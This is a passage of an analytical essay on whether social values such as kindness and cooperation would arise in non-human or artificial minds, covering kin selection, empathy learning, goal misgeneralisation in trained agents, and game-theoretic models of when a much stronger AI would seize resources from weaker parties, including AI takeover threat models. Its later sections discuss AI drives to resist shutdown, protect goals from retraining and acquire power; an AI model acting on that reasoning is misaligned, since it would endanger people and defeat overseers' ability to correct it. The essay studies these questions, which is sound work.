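C is the number of offspring the helper loses by helping, and B is the number the relative gains. The relatedness, r, is roughly how much more likely the relative is to carry the same gene than a random member of the population. It is 0.5 for full siblings and 1 for exact copies.

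Suppose that by helping, an individual has one fewer offspring and the recipient has 1.5 more. Selection opposes this help if the recipient is a sibling, where rB is 0.75, but favours it if the recipient is a copy, where rB is 1.5. In general, a sibling must gain more than twice what the helper loses, while a copy need only gain more than the helper loses. Selection would even favour a copy giving its life for another copy with slightly better reproductive prospects.

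In 1974 the biologist Robert Trivers pointed out a conflict between parents and children that is common in family life. A parent is equally related to both children, so selection favours parents who want one child to help the other whenever the benefit (B) is greater than the cost (C), but it favours children who help only when B is greater than 2C. If the benefit is 1.5 times the cost, the parent will want the child to share and the child will object. In a species of exact copies the two thresholds would be the same, so the species might have little use for rules about sharing among siblings. It might also have no idea of nepotism, because everyone would be equally related.

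The rule describes what selection favours over many generations, so it doesn't show that new copies will cooperate. Two copies of a program can cooperate fully if their goal is for the world to contain more paperclips, but if each copy's goal is to keep its own battery charged, they will compete for the only charger. Human identical twins have an r of 1 but still quarrel, presumably because twins were too rare for selection to give people special feelings about them. The cells of a human body are also nearly exact copies, but selection has had time to shape how they behave, and most die without leaving descendants while the body's eggs or sperm pass on its genes.

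### Sex

Siblings have a relatedness of 0.5 because sexual reproduction mixes the genes of two parents. If people reproduced by cloning themselves, siblings would be genetic copies of each other, which would change family loyalty as well as courtship. Cloning would also remove the original reason for sexual jealousy, romantic love and many ideas about modesty, fidelity and marriage. Clones might still form lasting partnerships, but they would have no reason to treat one kind of partner so differently from all the others.

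Sexual reproduction isn't enough to produce these values either. Sea urchins release eggs and sperm into the water, so they never need to meet their mates. An intelligent sea urchin would understand reproduction but might not understand romantic love.

### A long childhood

Human children depend on others for years. According to *Affect before diagnosis*, the CARE system binds mammalian parents to their offspring strongly enough for the bond to last through this period. The system plausibly also supports tenderness towards anyone small and helpless, and children's gratitude towards the people who raised them.

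Dependence may also affect how people understand themselves. Sarma and colleagues describe a proposal that fits Atzil's account of bonding. Because an infant relies on other people, it has to predict what they will do, and its idea of itself develops around predicting other minds. This could be why humans readily attend to things together and pursue shared plans. The proposal is plausible but hard to test, because every human infant is dependent and nearly all learn to do both.

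Unlike human children, young octopuses fend for themselves, and their mother usually dies around the time they hatch. Adolphs describes octopuses inflating themselves when threatened, squirting ink when danger is close, and camouflaging themselves when they only expect it. An intelligent octopus could therefore share our wariness without ever having had anyone to be grateful to. Similarly, an artificial mind that started with another mind's knowledge already installed might value a good teacher as a source of information but have no particular feeling for the young.

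### Death

Almost any agent with goals has a reason to keep existing, but people also think about death in ways that depend on it being permanent. Courage is admirable partly because the brave person may lose everything. Killing is the worst of ordinary crimes because nobody can undo it. People who know they will die care about their successors and about finishing things in time.

If a mind saved a copy of itself every night and was destroyed at noon, it would lose only that morning's experience. Its society might treat this as a serious theft of time but be horrified only when someone destroyed the backups. Such a mind would need little courage to run into a burning building. Promises could matter more, though, because the weight δ on the next meeting in the earlier condition for cooperation would be closer to 1.

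A learner can become cautious about bodily danger without any idea of death. Keramati and Gutkin simulated 100,000 learners that started 30 units from their set point and knew nothing about which states were dangerous. None strayed further than 61 units in 1,500 steps, because each step away was punishing, so they soon turned back. An animal can learn to avoid overheating in the same way, without finding out that extreme heat would kill it. A mind without a vulnerable body would need some other reason to be careful.

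### Disgust

Disgust keeps people away from rotting food, corpses and signs of disease. It also seems to underlie many rules about cleanliness and forbidden foods, and perhaps the feeling that some harmless acts are degrading. Psychologists disagree about how much it influences moral judgement. Disgust isn't among Panksepp's seven systems, but Adolphs counts it as an emotion, so the list of emotions is still unsettled.

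A mind that could not catch diseases would have no reason to recoil from a corpse. It might still avoid other kinds of contamination. Unknown code can harm software, for example, so a society of programs could develop strict rules about what its members accept from strangers. Those rules would serve some of the same purposes as human hygiene, but breaking them need not seem revolting. Without disgust, it would be harder to see why anyone would condemn an act that spread no contamination and hurt nobody.

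### Sorting the values

The table places each value with the broadest group of minds in which we have good reason to expect it. "Mammalian bodies" includes needs and emotions that some other animals share.

| Value | Depends mainly on | Is the placement disputed? |
|---|---|---|
| Staying able to act, as a means | Any goal-directed agent | Little, though some goals give no reason for it |
| Finding things out, as a means | Any goal-directed agent | Little |
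| Keeping agreements with partners one will meet again | Repeated dealings with others | Little, if neither side can do as well alone |
| Protecting one's reputation | Repeated dealings with others | Little, if information spreads reliably |
| Taking turns and dividing things fairly | Repeated dealings with others | **Disputed:** repeated dealings can also sustain unfair arrangements |
| Stopping when one has enough | Mammalian bodies | **Disputed:** a machine with satiable needs might do the same |
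| Enjoying novelty for its own sake | Mammalian bodies | **Disputed:** any capable learner may need curiosity |
| Caring about companions for their own sake | Mammalian bodies | **Disputed:** the four-step account expects it from repeated dealings, while Byrnes traces it to inborn social drives |
| Loyalty to family | Mammalian bodies | Little, though any evolved species that lives among relatives might have it |
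| Tenderness towards the young | Mammalian bodies | Little, though birds also raise their young |
| Romantic love and sexual jealousy | Mammalian bodies | **Disputed:** culture may account for much of their form |
| Avoiding rot and disease out of disgust | Mammalian bodies | Little |
| Particular table manners and food rituals | Human history | Little |
| Equal concern for all people | Human history | **Disputed:** careful reflection might lead other minds to it |

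## Whether values learned as means last as ends

The child in the earlier example came to value a friend because every meeting ended with food, and after ten meetings the friend's learned value was about 0.65. Suppose the food then stops and nothing replaces it. Each meeting now brings a reward of 0, so under the same learning rule the friend loses a tenth of whatever value remains. After n more meetings

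V = 0.65 × 0.9ⁿ

The friend is worth about 0.23 after ten of these meetings and 0.03 after thirty.

The lane to the friend's house loses its value later than the friend does. It was worth only 0.26 when the food stopped, less than the friend, so its value keeps rising for six more visits, to 0.37. After ten visits it is still worth 0.34, and the child now values the lane more than the friend. After thirty visits it is worth 0.10. A means further from the original reward can outlast a nearer one, but under this rule it still fades.

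The friend's value would last if the link to reward held. With food at every second meeting, it would settle at around 0.5. Most friends also provide many things, so losing one of those things makes little difference. A person could therefore value friends all her life, and seem to value them as ends, even though her attachment was just an accurate forecast of what friends bring. The rule also changes V only when the two meet, so if the friend moved away on the day the food ran out, V would stay at 0.65.

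Love for a parent doesn't seem to fade like this. Many psychologists once thought that infants love their mothers because mothers feed them. In *Nature of Love* (1958), Harlow objected that drives derived from food die out fairly quickly in experiments once the food stops, whereas people go on loving their mothers long after they stop depending on them. In *Love in Infant Monkeys* (1959), he concluded that infant monkeys become attached through the comfort of physical contact and that nursing matters little or not at all. This is good evidence against food as the source of the bond, but weaker evidence that a means became an end, because contact may have been rewarding from birth.

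### Whether feelings about oneself spread to others

A learner might also come to care about others because it extends its feelings about its own states to theirs. Beren Millidge defends this idea in *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models* (2023). No animal can experience every situation, so its brain has to learn a reward model, which estimates how good or bad a new situation is from its similarity to familiar ones. Millidge argues that the brain represents "I am in pain" and "she is in pain" in overlapping ways, since separate concepts for self and others would take at least twice the storage and data. The reward model then treats her pain as somewhat bad, even if only the animal's own pain is innately punishing.

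The theory predicts more empathy for those who resemble us, and people do empathise more with their own group and with species closely related to ours. It also predicts some empathy in nearly all mammals. Rats, for example, will go without food if the lever that delivers it also gives another rat a painful shock.

Byrnes replies in *Against empathy-by-default* (2024) that further learning would soon separate getting something good oneself from seeing someone else get it. He compares the two cases to tofu and feta, which look alike. A child who loves tofu may expect to love feta, but only until they taste it. Eating tofu fills Byrnes up, but watching a friend eat it doesn't. A brain that can tell these situations apart well enough to know when to chew can also value them differently. Byrnes accepts that a baby who likes hugs might briefly enjoy seeing someone else get one, but he doesn't expect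 the feeling to last.

A small model shows how both could be right about part of this. Let the value of a hug be the sum of two weights, one for what all hugs have in common (s) and one for who gets the hug (m for me, y for you):

V(my hug) = s + m

V(your hug) = s + y

All three weights start at 0, and only the baby's own hugs bring a reward, of 1. If the baby has experienced only its own hugs, gradual error correction gives s = m = 0.5. Seeing someone else hugged is then worth 0.5, although it has never brought a reward, which is the spillover Millidge describes. But once the baby has often seen others hugged without being rewarded, the weights settle at s = 1/3, m = 2/3 and y = −1/3. Its own hugs are still worth 1, but other people's are now worth 0. The overlap between the two cases still adds a positive value, s, but y cancels it when someone else is hugged, so the overlap no longer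 gives the baby a reason to care.

Byrnes had raised the same objection in a comment on Millidge's essay, using chocolate as an example. If someone expects pleasure when they see another person eat chocolate but doesn't get any, the expectation should disappear. Millidge answered that much empathy does disappear, as people become desensitised to things they see often. Where it survives, he suggested, some other mechanism probably turns the empathic signal into real reward, perhaps making a friend's happiness pleasant and an enemy's unpleasant. That is close to Byrnes's own theory, except that Millidge leaves open whether the mechanism is learned or innate. Millidge also agreed with commenters that strong optimisation would remove the effect from an artificial mind, but he hopes that designers could strengthen it first.

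Some spillover could survive because it does almost no harm. People wince when they see a stranger punched in the stomach, and Byrnes explains why the brain might be slow to correct this. If a flash in the corner of the eye has a 2% chance of preceding a blow, it is worth tensing the stomach every time, even though this helps only about once in fifty times. A commenter on Millidge's essay thought that learning might leave a harmless flinch alone but should remove any empathy that makes an animal change its plans to its own disadvantage. If so, something else must explain why the rat forgoes food.

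### Empathy built by association

In *Empathy is not in our genes* (2018), the psychologist Cecilia Heyes argues that ordinary learning sustains empathy. She distinguishes automatically catching a feeling from the slower process of interpreting it and deciding what to do. She argues that the automatic part consists of learned associations between how an emotion feels and how it looks or sounds from outside. A baby hears its own crying while it is distressed. It can't see its own frown, but adults show it one by copying its expressions. In one study of babies and carers face to face, their behaviour matched about once a minute, and in 79% of these matches the adult had copied the baby.

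Several findings support her. Rats and mice that see another animal being shocked freeze only if they have been shocked themselves. Newborns cry when they hear other newborns cry, which looks innate, but they cry less at the cries of older infants, which sound less like their own. Some evidence suggests they cry most at recordings of themselves, though one study found the reverse. A 1982 experiment gave adults pleasant experiences when they saw another person in distress, and unpleasant ones when they saw the person feeling pleasure. After just 16 trials, the participants' faces and bodily responses showed indifference to the other person's feelings, or even something like envy and sadism.

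On this account, other people's distress often predicts one's own. A loud bang frightens everyone in the room, so experience keeps confirming the association and there is no error to correct. This answers Byrnes's objection for dangers that people share, but not for the chocolate example. It also makes empathy depend on the surroundings. A mind that regularly gained when others suffered could learn the opposite response through the same mechanism, and Heyes found no evidence that people learn matching responses more easily than mismatched ones.

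Catching someone's feeling also differs from caring about that person. Heyes accepts that genes contribute to differences in empathy between people, perhaps by affecting social motivation. Her evidence is therefore compatible with Byrnes's theory, in which learned patterns detect another person's feelings and an inborn circuit makes those feelings matter to the observer.

### From useful conduct to moral principle

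Kindness might last without spillover or special circuits if it nearly always benefited the person being kind. A commenter on Byrnes's essay argued that in a very social species, whose young can't look after themselves, the well-being of others predicts one's own. Byrnes answered that people readily drop childhood lessons when their situation changes. As a child he learned that driving was dangerous and forbidden for him, but he started driving without hesitation once he was old enough. He added that adolescents often care little about their parents' well-being even while they still depend on it. The commenter replied that people don't need to internalise kindness permanently, and that they keep being kind because they correctly predict, in almost every setting, that others will treat them well in return.

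That reply defends kindness as a well-supported means to other ends. Byrnes thinks people rightly distrust such kindness, because it ends when betrayal becomes advantageous. He contrasts it with kindness that comes from an innate drive. He doubts that there is a third kind, which begins as self-interest and persists through overgeneralisation, because adults drop habits that no longer serve their purpose, such as wearing a winter coat once they are in the tropics.

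Matthew Barnett defended something like the third kind in the same discussion. He argued that in a society with working laws, most people learn that theft and violence don't benefit them, and they come to think of these acts as wrong, not just unwise. As a result, they don't betray each other as soon as circumstances change, though their morality will change over a longer period. Byrnes objected that using a bookmark is also nearly always a good idea, yet nobody feels guilty about not using one when a book is too fragile. He thinks people moralise norms because they have an innate drive to take pride in following them.

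Barnett agreed that people moralise only some useful behaviour, and suggested that they do so where it earns trust. Someone who thinks stealing is wrong is a safer guest than someone who finds it unprofitable. Like Gauthier's argument, this explains why a lasting principle could be more useful than a calculation. It doesn't explain how a learner would form one, since the advantage of being trusted could have favoured an innate drive just as well as a learned principle.

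### Motives that outlive their origins

In *The Functional Autonomy of Motives*, the psychologist Gordon Allport (1937) argued that means often become ends. He thought that adult motives grow out of earlier needs but no longer depend on them, as a tree no longer depends on its seed. A sailor who went to sea to earn a living becomes a rich banker and still longs for the sea. A craftsman can't bring himself to do a slipshod job, even when careful work loses him money. A mother who at first looks after an unwanted child because she fears what the neighbours will say comes to love it, and stands by it when it grows up to be a criminal.

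These cases are familiar, but they don't rule out other rewards that are still present. The sea may have offered the sailor excitement as well as wages, the craftsman may take pride in his work, and the mother may have an innate drive to care for her child that took time to awaken. Allport himself accepted that a simple conditioned reflex dies out without reinforcement, as when a dog stops salivating at a bell that is no longer followed by food.

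His animal examples are easier to interpret. In one experiment, a researcher irritated rats' ears with collodion, a sticky liquid, and the rats scratched and cleaned them. A month after the experiment began, the ears looked healthy under a microscope, but the rats still made many more cleaning movements than untreated rats. The movements had outlasted their purpose, at least for a time, but it would be odd to say that the rats had come to value scratching.

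Psychologists later developed a test, called outcome devaluation, for whether a behaviour still depends on its original purpose. They train a rat to press a lever for food, then make the food unattractive, either by making the rat ill after it eats or by letting it eat its fill. When the rat returns to the lever, no food arrives, so it can't learn anything new from the result. If it was pressing to get the food, it should now press less.

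In the classic experiment, published by Christopher Adams in 1982, rats made either 100 or 500 lever presses rewarded with food before the researchers paired the food with illness. The rats with less training then pressed less than rats whose food had not been paired with illness, but the rats with more training went on pressing. *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* credits Adams with the discovery and notes that a long series of studies replicated it. Rats can also become insensitive to the food's value quickly. In *Lever Insertion as a Salient Stimulus Promoting Insensitivity to Outcome Devaluation*, the lever slid into the cage at the start of each trial. The 13 rats still took account of the food's value after one session but soon stopped doing so.

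Long practice doesn't always have this effect. In *Maintained goal-directed control with overtraining on ratio schedules*, Garr, Padovan-Hernandez and colleagues (2021) rewarded rats according to how many times they pressed a lever, and found that the food's value seemed to influence the rats more as training went on. In *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats*, rats that had worked for alcohol in at least 100 sessions still pressed less right after having some.

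Even a firm habit isn't an end, because an end would guide an animal to new actions when the old ones failed. *Accelerated habit formation following amphetamine exposure is reversed by D1* describes rats that kept pressing a lever for food that had made them ill, although they made fewer visits to the tray where the food used to arrive. They evidently no longer wanted the food, and were only repeating one movement. When pressing produced the food again, the rats that had received only saline pressed less, while rats given a dopamine-blocking drug did not.

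### Agents that learn the wrong goal

Artificial agents can pursue a means more flexibly than a rat with a habit. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first demonstrations of goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them to pursue a goal its designers didn't intend. The researchers trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game whose only reward is for reaching a coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved it, the agent still dodged enemies and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. In a later test, *CoinRun* (2023), such an agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, against 55.50% for a baseline agent. The small difference may only reflect better dodging.

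Another of their games is closer to the question of means and ends. An agent earned reward for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth having. When the researchers gave it twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half were useless. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the on-screen pictures of the keys it was carrying.

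The agents made these mistakes because their training seldom or never separated the two goals. Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the error. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that an agent trained with the coin's position varying only within the last fifth of the level would pursue the coin anywhere in the level. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves more generally that an agent trained in an environment that doesn't distinguish between two goals may pursue the wrong one elsewhere.

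*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) explains why a few telling cases may not be enough. Suppose the true goal and its substitute come apart in one training situation in 1,000, and pursuing the substitute there loses a reward of 1. The average loss is

0.001 × 1 = 0.001

so training that stops within 0.01 of the best possible average can leave the substitute in place. The paper's alternative is to minimise the largest loss in any situation, which here is 1, and it proves that an agent trained nearly to the optimum on this measure is robust to the problem. Evolution and ordinary experience are more like the averaging method. A mind whose friends had almost always been useful would have had little occasion to learn whether it wanted the friends or the benefits.

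Agents can also keep an old goal while they learn a new one. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to find coloured shapes in mazes. Twelve learned one target, and the other 96 learned two in sequence. The researchers then had each agent choose between two objects in 276 pairings. The choices were consistent enough that a simple score for each object correctly predicted which one an agent would choose more often in about 90% of the pairings not used to fit the scores. After learning a second target, agents still favoured features of the first, even when those features no longer earned reward. When the two targets shared a feature, agents valued it more strongly and learned less about whatever was new, so the order of training affected what they came to value.

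This is the best evidence here that an early value can survive a change of reward. But the second-stage mazes contained only the new target, so an agent that still preferred the old one lost no reward by it.

### Learning that continues and learning that stops

How long a learner goes on valuing a means that no longer serves its purpose depends on how fast the learner corrects its mistakes. At a learning rate of 0.1, the value it places on a friend halves after about seven meetings without food. At 0.01, this takes 69 meetings. An artificial agent whose designers fix its settings after training has a learning rate of 0, so it would go on valuing a friend at 0.65 however many meetings passed without food. Langosco and colleagues tested their agents after learning had stopped, so the key collector might have given up its useless keys if it had gone on learning.

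Stopping an AI's learning preserves a social value but doesn't make it secure, because the designers could resume training at any time. It also preserves the AI's errors. An animal's learning can't be turned off in this way, although it may slow with age. In a mind that learns throughout its life, a value lasts only if it survives repeated evidence that acting on it no longer brings rewards.

An agent that could inspect and edit its own values could drop the values it held as means sooner and keep those it held as ends longer. If it found that it valued a friend at 0.65 only because the friend predicted food, it could set that value to 0 on the day the food ran out, without waiting for thirty meetings without food to lower it. If it cared about the friend as an end, it would have a reason to protect that concern from further learning, as Bostrom expects agents to protect their final goals.

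Inspection might not give a clear answer, though. The CoinRun agent had one part that chose actions and another that estimated how good each situation was. The estimates were highest beside the wall at the end of the level, where the coin had usually been. But when the researchers made the wall passable, the agent ran through it all 114 times it got there. If an agent like this looked for its own goal, it would find two, reaching the wall and running past it, and neither involves the coin.

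### An experiment that could tell the difference

Watching what an agent chooses isn't enough to tell whether it values something as a means or as an end. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives the example of Alice, who picks vegetables over ice cream. She may enjoy vegetables, or she may eat them as a means to something else. The paper shows that an AI assistant that mistakes her means for her ends can cause very bad results in some environments.

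A better experiment would begin with an artificial learner whose reward function contains nothing social, so that no hidden drive could explain the result. The learner would get food by helping a companion, in many different settings. The researchers would then end the food for good and let the learner go on meeting the companion, with its learning switched on, until an ordinary forecast would have faded almost to nothing. Helping would have a small cost. Finally, the old way of helping would stop working and the learner would have to discover a new one. The possible results are:

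| What the learner has acquired | After many meetings without food | When only a new way of helping works |
|---|---|---|
| A means | It stops helping | It doesn't look for the new way |
| A habit | It may repeat the old action for a time | It repeats the old action or gives up |
| An end | It goes on helping despite the cost | It learns the new way |

A control group that still received food would show whether the learner could find the new way at all.

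*Value Internalization* (Rong and Kleiman-Weiner, 2024) comes closest to this design. A caregiver rewarded a simulated learner for moving a boulder so that another agent could reach its goal. After 2,400 rounds the caregiver left. The ordinary learner kept learning without the reward and soon stopped helping. Another version had used the caregiver's rewards to train an internal model that supplied similar rewards after she left, and it continued to help in new layouts. In a simpler task, where the learner had to reach a green square and each step forward carried a small penalty, the internal model also let it improve in more cluttered rooms than those it had trained in, which is more than a habit could do.

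A learner with the right internal mechanism can come to pursue what others once rewarded it for, even after those rewards stop. In this study, the researchers built that mechanism in, and the internal model trained only on the caregiver's rewards, so her absence never counted as evidence against it. The quality of the value also depended on how much the model had learned before she left. With a twelfth of the usual training data, the model rewarded the learner for going round in circles.

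Rong and Kleiman-Weiner suggest that such machinery benefits any agent that can't plan far enough ahead to work out why its teachers' goals are worth pursuing. If so, evolution might favor minds that turn some means into ends, as Byrnes's argument about poor planners also implies. But the claim that any learning mind comes to value its friends requires that a learner without this kind of internal model develop one by itself, and the experiment doesn't test whether that would happen.

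## Whether cooperation lasts when one side is far stronger

A trader who meets the same partner every week has a reason to be honest, because a cheated partner will stop trading. That reason disappears if the trader can take the partner's whole stock by force and never needs to trade again. The views about shared values therefore lead to different predictions about a mind that becomes much stronger than its neighbours. If it learned to cooperate only as a means, it should stop once it can gain more by force, but if it cares about its neighbours as an end, it has a reason to leave them alone even when they can't resist.

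### When taking pays better than trading

Suppose cooperation brings an agent 3 a round, and the agent gives each round 0.9 times the weight of the one before. Cooperating for ever is then worth 3/(1 − 0.9), or 30. The agent could instead try to seize everything its partner has. Success is worth 100, the attempt costs 5 whether or not it succeeds, and cooperation ends either way. If p is the chance of success, the attempt is worth

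100p − 5

At a 20% chance, attacking yields an expected 15, so the agent does better to keep cooperating. At 90%, it yields 85, so the agent does better to attack. Attacking becomes the better choice above 35%, where 100p − 5 = 30. The agent's choice changes because its partner is weaker, while its own goals stay the same.

Carl Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, makes the same comparison for artificial minds. An AI that might defeat humanity but can't be confident of it has less reason to try, because cooperation looks better when success is doubtful. Shulman suggests building systems whose demands people could satisfy cheaply, and making credible promises that narrow the gap between what an AI gets by cooperating and what it could get by winning. Changes like these move the threshold a long way:

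| Version of the example | Chance of success above which seizure pays |
|---|---|
| As above | 35% |
| Cooperation brings 6 a round | 65% |
| An attempt costs 50 | 80% |
| The agent wants so little that success is worth only 40 | 87.5% |
| Success is worth 200 | 17.5% |

A weak agent might discourage a stronger one from attacking it by visibly committing itself to revenge, an idea that the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, credits to Shulman. This works only if the weak agent can still do damage after it loses.

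Patience sustains cooperation between equals, but it does little for the weak. Suppose the prize of 100 is really a stream of 10 a round. If δ is the weight on the next round, the threshold becomes

p = 0.3 + 0.5(1 − δ)

This falls from 35% when δ is 0.9 to 30.5% when δ is 0.99. A more patient agent cares more about both future trade and future plunder.

Fear of attack can lower the threshold further. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) models people who must either trust an AI or attack it first. If the AI would gain by fighting people who trusted it, the only equilibrium is for both sides to fight. If the agent in the example thought there was a 20% chance each round that its partner would attack and end their cooperation, cooperating would be worth only about 10.7, and seizure would be the better choice at any chance of success above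 16%.

### What a strong agent would want from a weak one

Instrumental convergence gives agents with very different goals a motive for seizure. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), Omohundro argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain "drives". He doesn't mean inborn circuits like hunger, but tendencies that will be present unless something counteracts them:

- to understand and improve themselves
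- to make their goals explicit and pursue them consistently
- to protect those goals from change, and their measures of success from corruption
- to protect themselves from harm
- to acquire resources and use them efficiently.

Bostrom's list of convergent means covers much the same ground.

Omohundro's main example is a robot that wants only to win chess games. It would resist being unplugged, because it could then win no more games, and it would want money for chess books and tutors. In *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), he writes that such systems will take resources from others by "trade, manipulation, theft, domination, or murder". A robot that cared only about chess would choose between trade and the other methods by the resources each required and its chance of success.

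Such an agent may never have enough resources. Bostrom points out that even a mind that cared only about its home planet could use matter from elsewhere to calculate better plans and build stronger defences. Once it could launch probes that copied themselves, acquiring more would take very little effort. He expects less expansion from agents that face rivals of similar strength, since the rivals may already hold whatever is worth taking.

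### Whether most goals favour power

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, proved a version of the claim. They define an agent's power in a situation as how well it could do from there, averaged over many possible reward functions. Suppose that each place where the agent might end up has a random reward between 0 and 1. An agent that can reach only one place gets 0.5 on average, while an agent that can choose among k places gets

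k/(k + 1)

which is 0.67 for two places and 0.9 for nine. The theorem says, roughly, that if one action leaves open everything another does and more, allowing for relabelling, then it is the best action under most reward functions. Being switched off leaves an agent with a single state that it can never leave. If that state is one of ten possible final states, and each is equally likely to be the agent's favourite, the agent does best to avoid it nine times out of ten.

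The proof concerns agents that act optimally, and Turner and colleagues leave agents that learn for later work. The theorem also counts possible reward functions regardless of how likely each one is.

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow gets weaker results when he assumes an agent's goals are random. He allows the agent to have desires about its own actions as well as their outcomes, so it might simply dislike seizing things. In a single choice between two actions, random desires of this kind favour each action equally often. He finds only three general biases: towards actions that leave less to chance, towards keeping one's current desires, and towards having more choices later.

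A small example illustrates the second bias. An agent will soon choose between two prizes, but it could first alter its desires so that it was certain to choose the first. It could end up with the first prize and its desires intact, the second prize and its desires intact, or the first prize and altered desires. Each result is equally likely to be the one it now likes best, and two of the three leave its desires intact, so it does best to keep its desires two-thirds of the time. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (Southan, Ward and Semler, 2025) goes further than Gallow and denies that instrumental rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals at all.

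Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, self-improvement, technology or resources. A bias towards having more choices can endanger the agent. Suppose an agent can either take a safe option that ends the game or play Russian roulette, and it faces the same choice again each time it survives. Most possible plans begin with a round of roulette, so an agent with random desires would probably play.

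This is a good reason not to predict conquest just because we don't know what an agent wants. It is less reassuring when an agent always wants more of something and doesn't care how it gets it. A paperclip maker that is indifferent to theft would still compare the two sums in the example.

Tarsney shows that agents with different goals may disagree about which position is stronger. An agent that likes most outcomes mainly wants the power to prevent the few bad ones, while an agent that dislikes most outcomes wants the power to secure the few good ones. But almost any agent that maximises expected utility would like near-absolute power, which is the ability to bring about nearly any outcome. The theory therefore makes its firmest prediction about agents whose goals we don't know when such power is within reach, which is also when the weak have the least protection. In a world of many rivals,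 where seeking power is risky and means giving up a quiet life, he thinks the theory may predict very little.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that agents don't pursue everything that would be useful to them. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare. He argues that anyone who predicts that AI will ruin humanity must show that it would accept humanity's ruin to gain power. This is a fair demand, but his example also supports the distinction between means and ends. Thorstad holds back because he values these things for their own sake, while someone who feared only the police would rob the bank if he could get away with it.

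### Selfish reasons to hold back

A strong agent may gain more by trading with the weak than by robbing them. A surgeon who types faster than her secretary still benefits from employing him, because every hour she spends typing is an hour she can't spend on surgery. *The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem* (2026) argues that people and AI would likewise gain more from cooperating than either would from dominating the other.

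But a trading partner also uses land, food and energy that the stronger side might want. Gains from trade protect the weaker side only while its work is worth more to the stronger side than the resources it uses. Horses could still pull carts as well as before when engines arrived, but their work was no longer worth the cost of their feed. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules around 1915 and only about 3 million by 1960.

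Third parties might also punish an aggressor. At a 90% chance of success, seizure in the example is worth 55 more than cooperation. If each neighbour that broke off relations reduced the aggressor's payoff by 10, six neighbours would have to do so to deter the seizure. A neighbour that expected only four others to join in would have little reason to act, since five wouldn't be enough.

*Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) describes a similar threshold in a model of the United States pressing Denmark over Greenland. Coercion can succeed when no third party enforces the rules, but cooperation can hold if enough NATO members do. The researchers also had eight AI models play 3,604 such games, and coercive framing made all of them escalate more. They learned from human writing about politics, so the games are weak evidence about minds that didn't. Enforcement fails against an agent that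 is stronger than all its neighbours combined and needs nothing from them.

Even an agent far stronger than those around it might one day meet something stronger. In *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, Glass (2026) imagines two species meeting in space, one of them at least a century ahead. The stronger species alone decides whether to share a prize or take it all, but whoever is stronger at a later meeting can read its rule of conduct. Glass wrote nine such rules in plain language and had a language model work out what each would do to each of the others, with every rule playing both the strong and the weak side. The winner shared with exactly those who would share with it. Always taking came last, and always sharing came second to last.

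Sharing did well because the second half of a prize is worth less than the first. Glass sets the worth of an amount v at ln(1 + v). With a prize of 60, the strong side gives up

ln 61 − ln 31 ≈ 0.68

by sharing, while the weak side gains ln 31, or about 3.43. If an agent expects to be the weak side once in the future, sharing now is worthwhile if it raises the chance of generous treatment then by more than 0.68/3.43, or about 20 percentage points. If every unit were worth the same, sharing would cost 30 to gain 30, and only certainty would justify it.

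One of the nine rules protects players who never retaliate by treating each player as that player would treat someone who always shares. An exploiter gains 0.68 from each helpless victim but loses 3.43 to each protector, so it comes out ahead only if there are more than five victims per protector. But another rule takes from the unconditionally generous, on the grounds that their generosity helps cheats. Whether defenceless players survive depends on which of these rules is common.

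In Glass's tournament, every player is weak as often as it is strong, and nothing is hidden. An agent confident that it would never meet a stronger one, or that no stronger one could learn what it had done, would have no such reason to share. It might still worry about an unseen observer. Bostrom notes that a superintelligence might think it lives in a simulation run by another superintelligence, and that its reasons would then depend on what kind of simulation it suspected. An observer might reward either mercy or ruthlessness.

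### What a little concern could do

Concern for the weak as an end changes the calculation in a different way. Suppose the strong agent in the example is certain to succeed, so that seizure is worth 95 and cooperation 30. Suppose also that seizure would cost the weak side 1,000, and that the agent gives this loss a weight of λ. It will hold back if

1,000λ > 65

or if λ is greater than 0.065. The weak side's power to resist or retaliate appears nowhere in this condition. Self-interested cooperation depends on the balance of power, while concern held as an end need not, although a large enough prize can outweigh either. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a similar point about nation-states, which may seek power without obliterating their rivals because they also care at least modestly about people in other countries.

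If the strong give up very little by sparing the weak, even a tiny amount of concern is enough for them to do so. The Earth receives less than half a billionth of the sun's light. Suppose an AI values all of the sun's light at 1 and human survival at λ. If people are no threat to it, it will leave them the Earth's share of the light as long as λ is more than half a billionth.

Paul Christiano thinks this much concern is quite plausible, because a trace of kindness uses so few of its owner's resources that selection would hardly act against it. A mind with many separate preferences also has many chances to include a kind one. He doesn't claim such a mind would be safe, and in the same discussion he put the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at about 50%.

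Yudkowsky answers that an AI wouldn't give something up just because the loss would be small. When Bernard Arnault's fortune was $170 billion, about $77 was the same fraction of it as the Earth's share of the Sun's light, and Arnault wouldn't hand $77 to any stranger who asked. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks an AI would spare people merely because doing so would take few of its resources. It doesn't refute Christiano, who is talking about a mind that cares slightly about people, and rich people do give money to strangers they care about.

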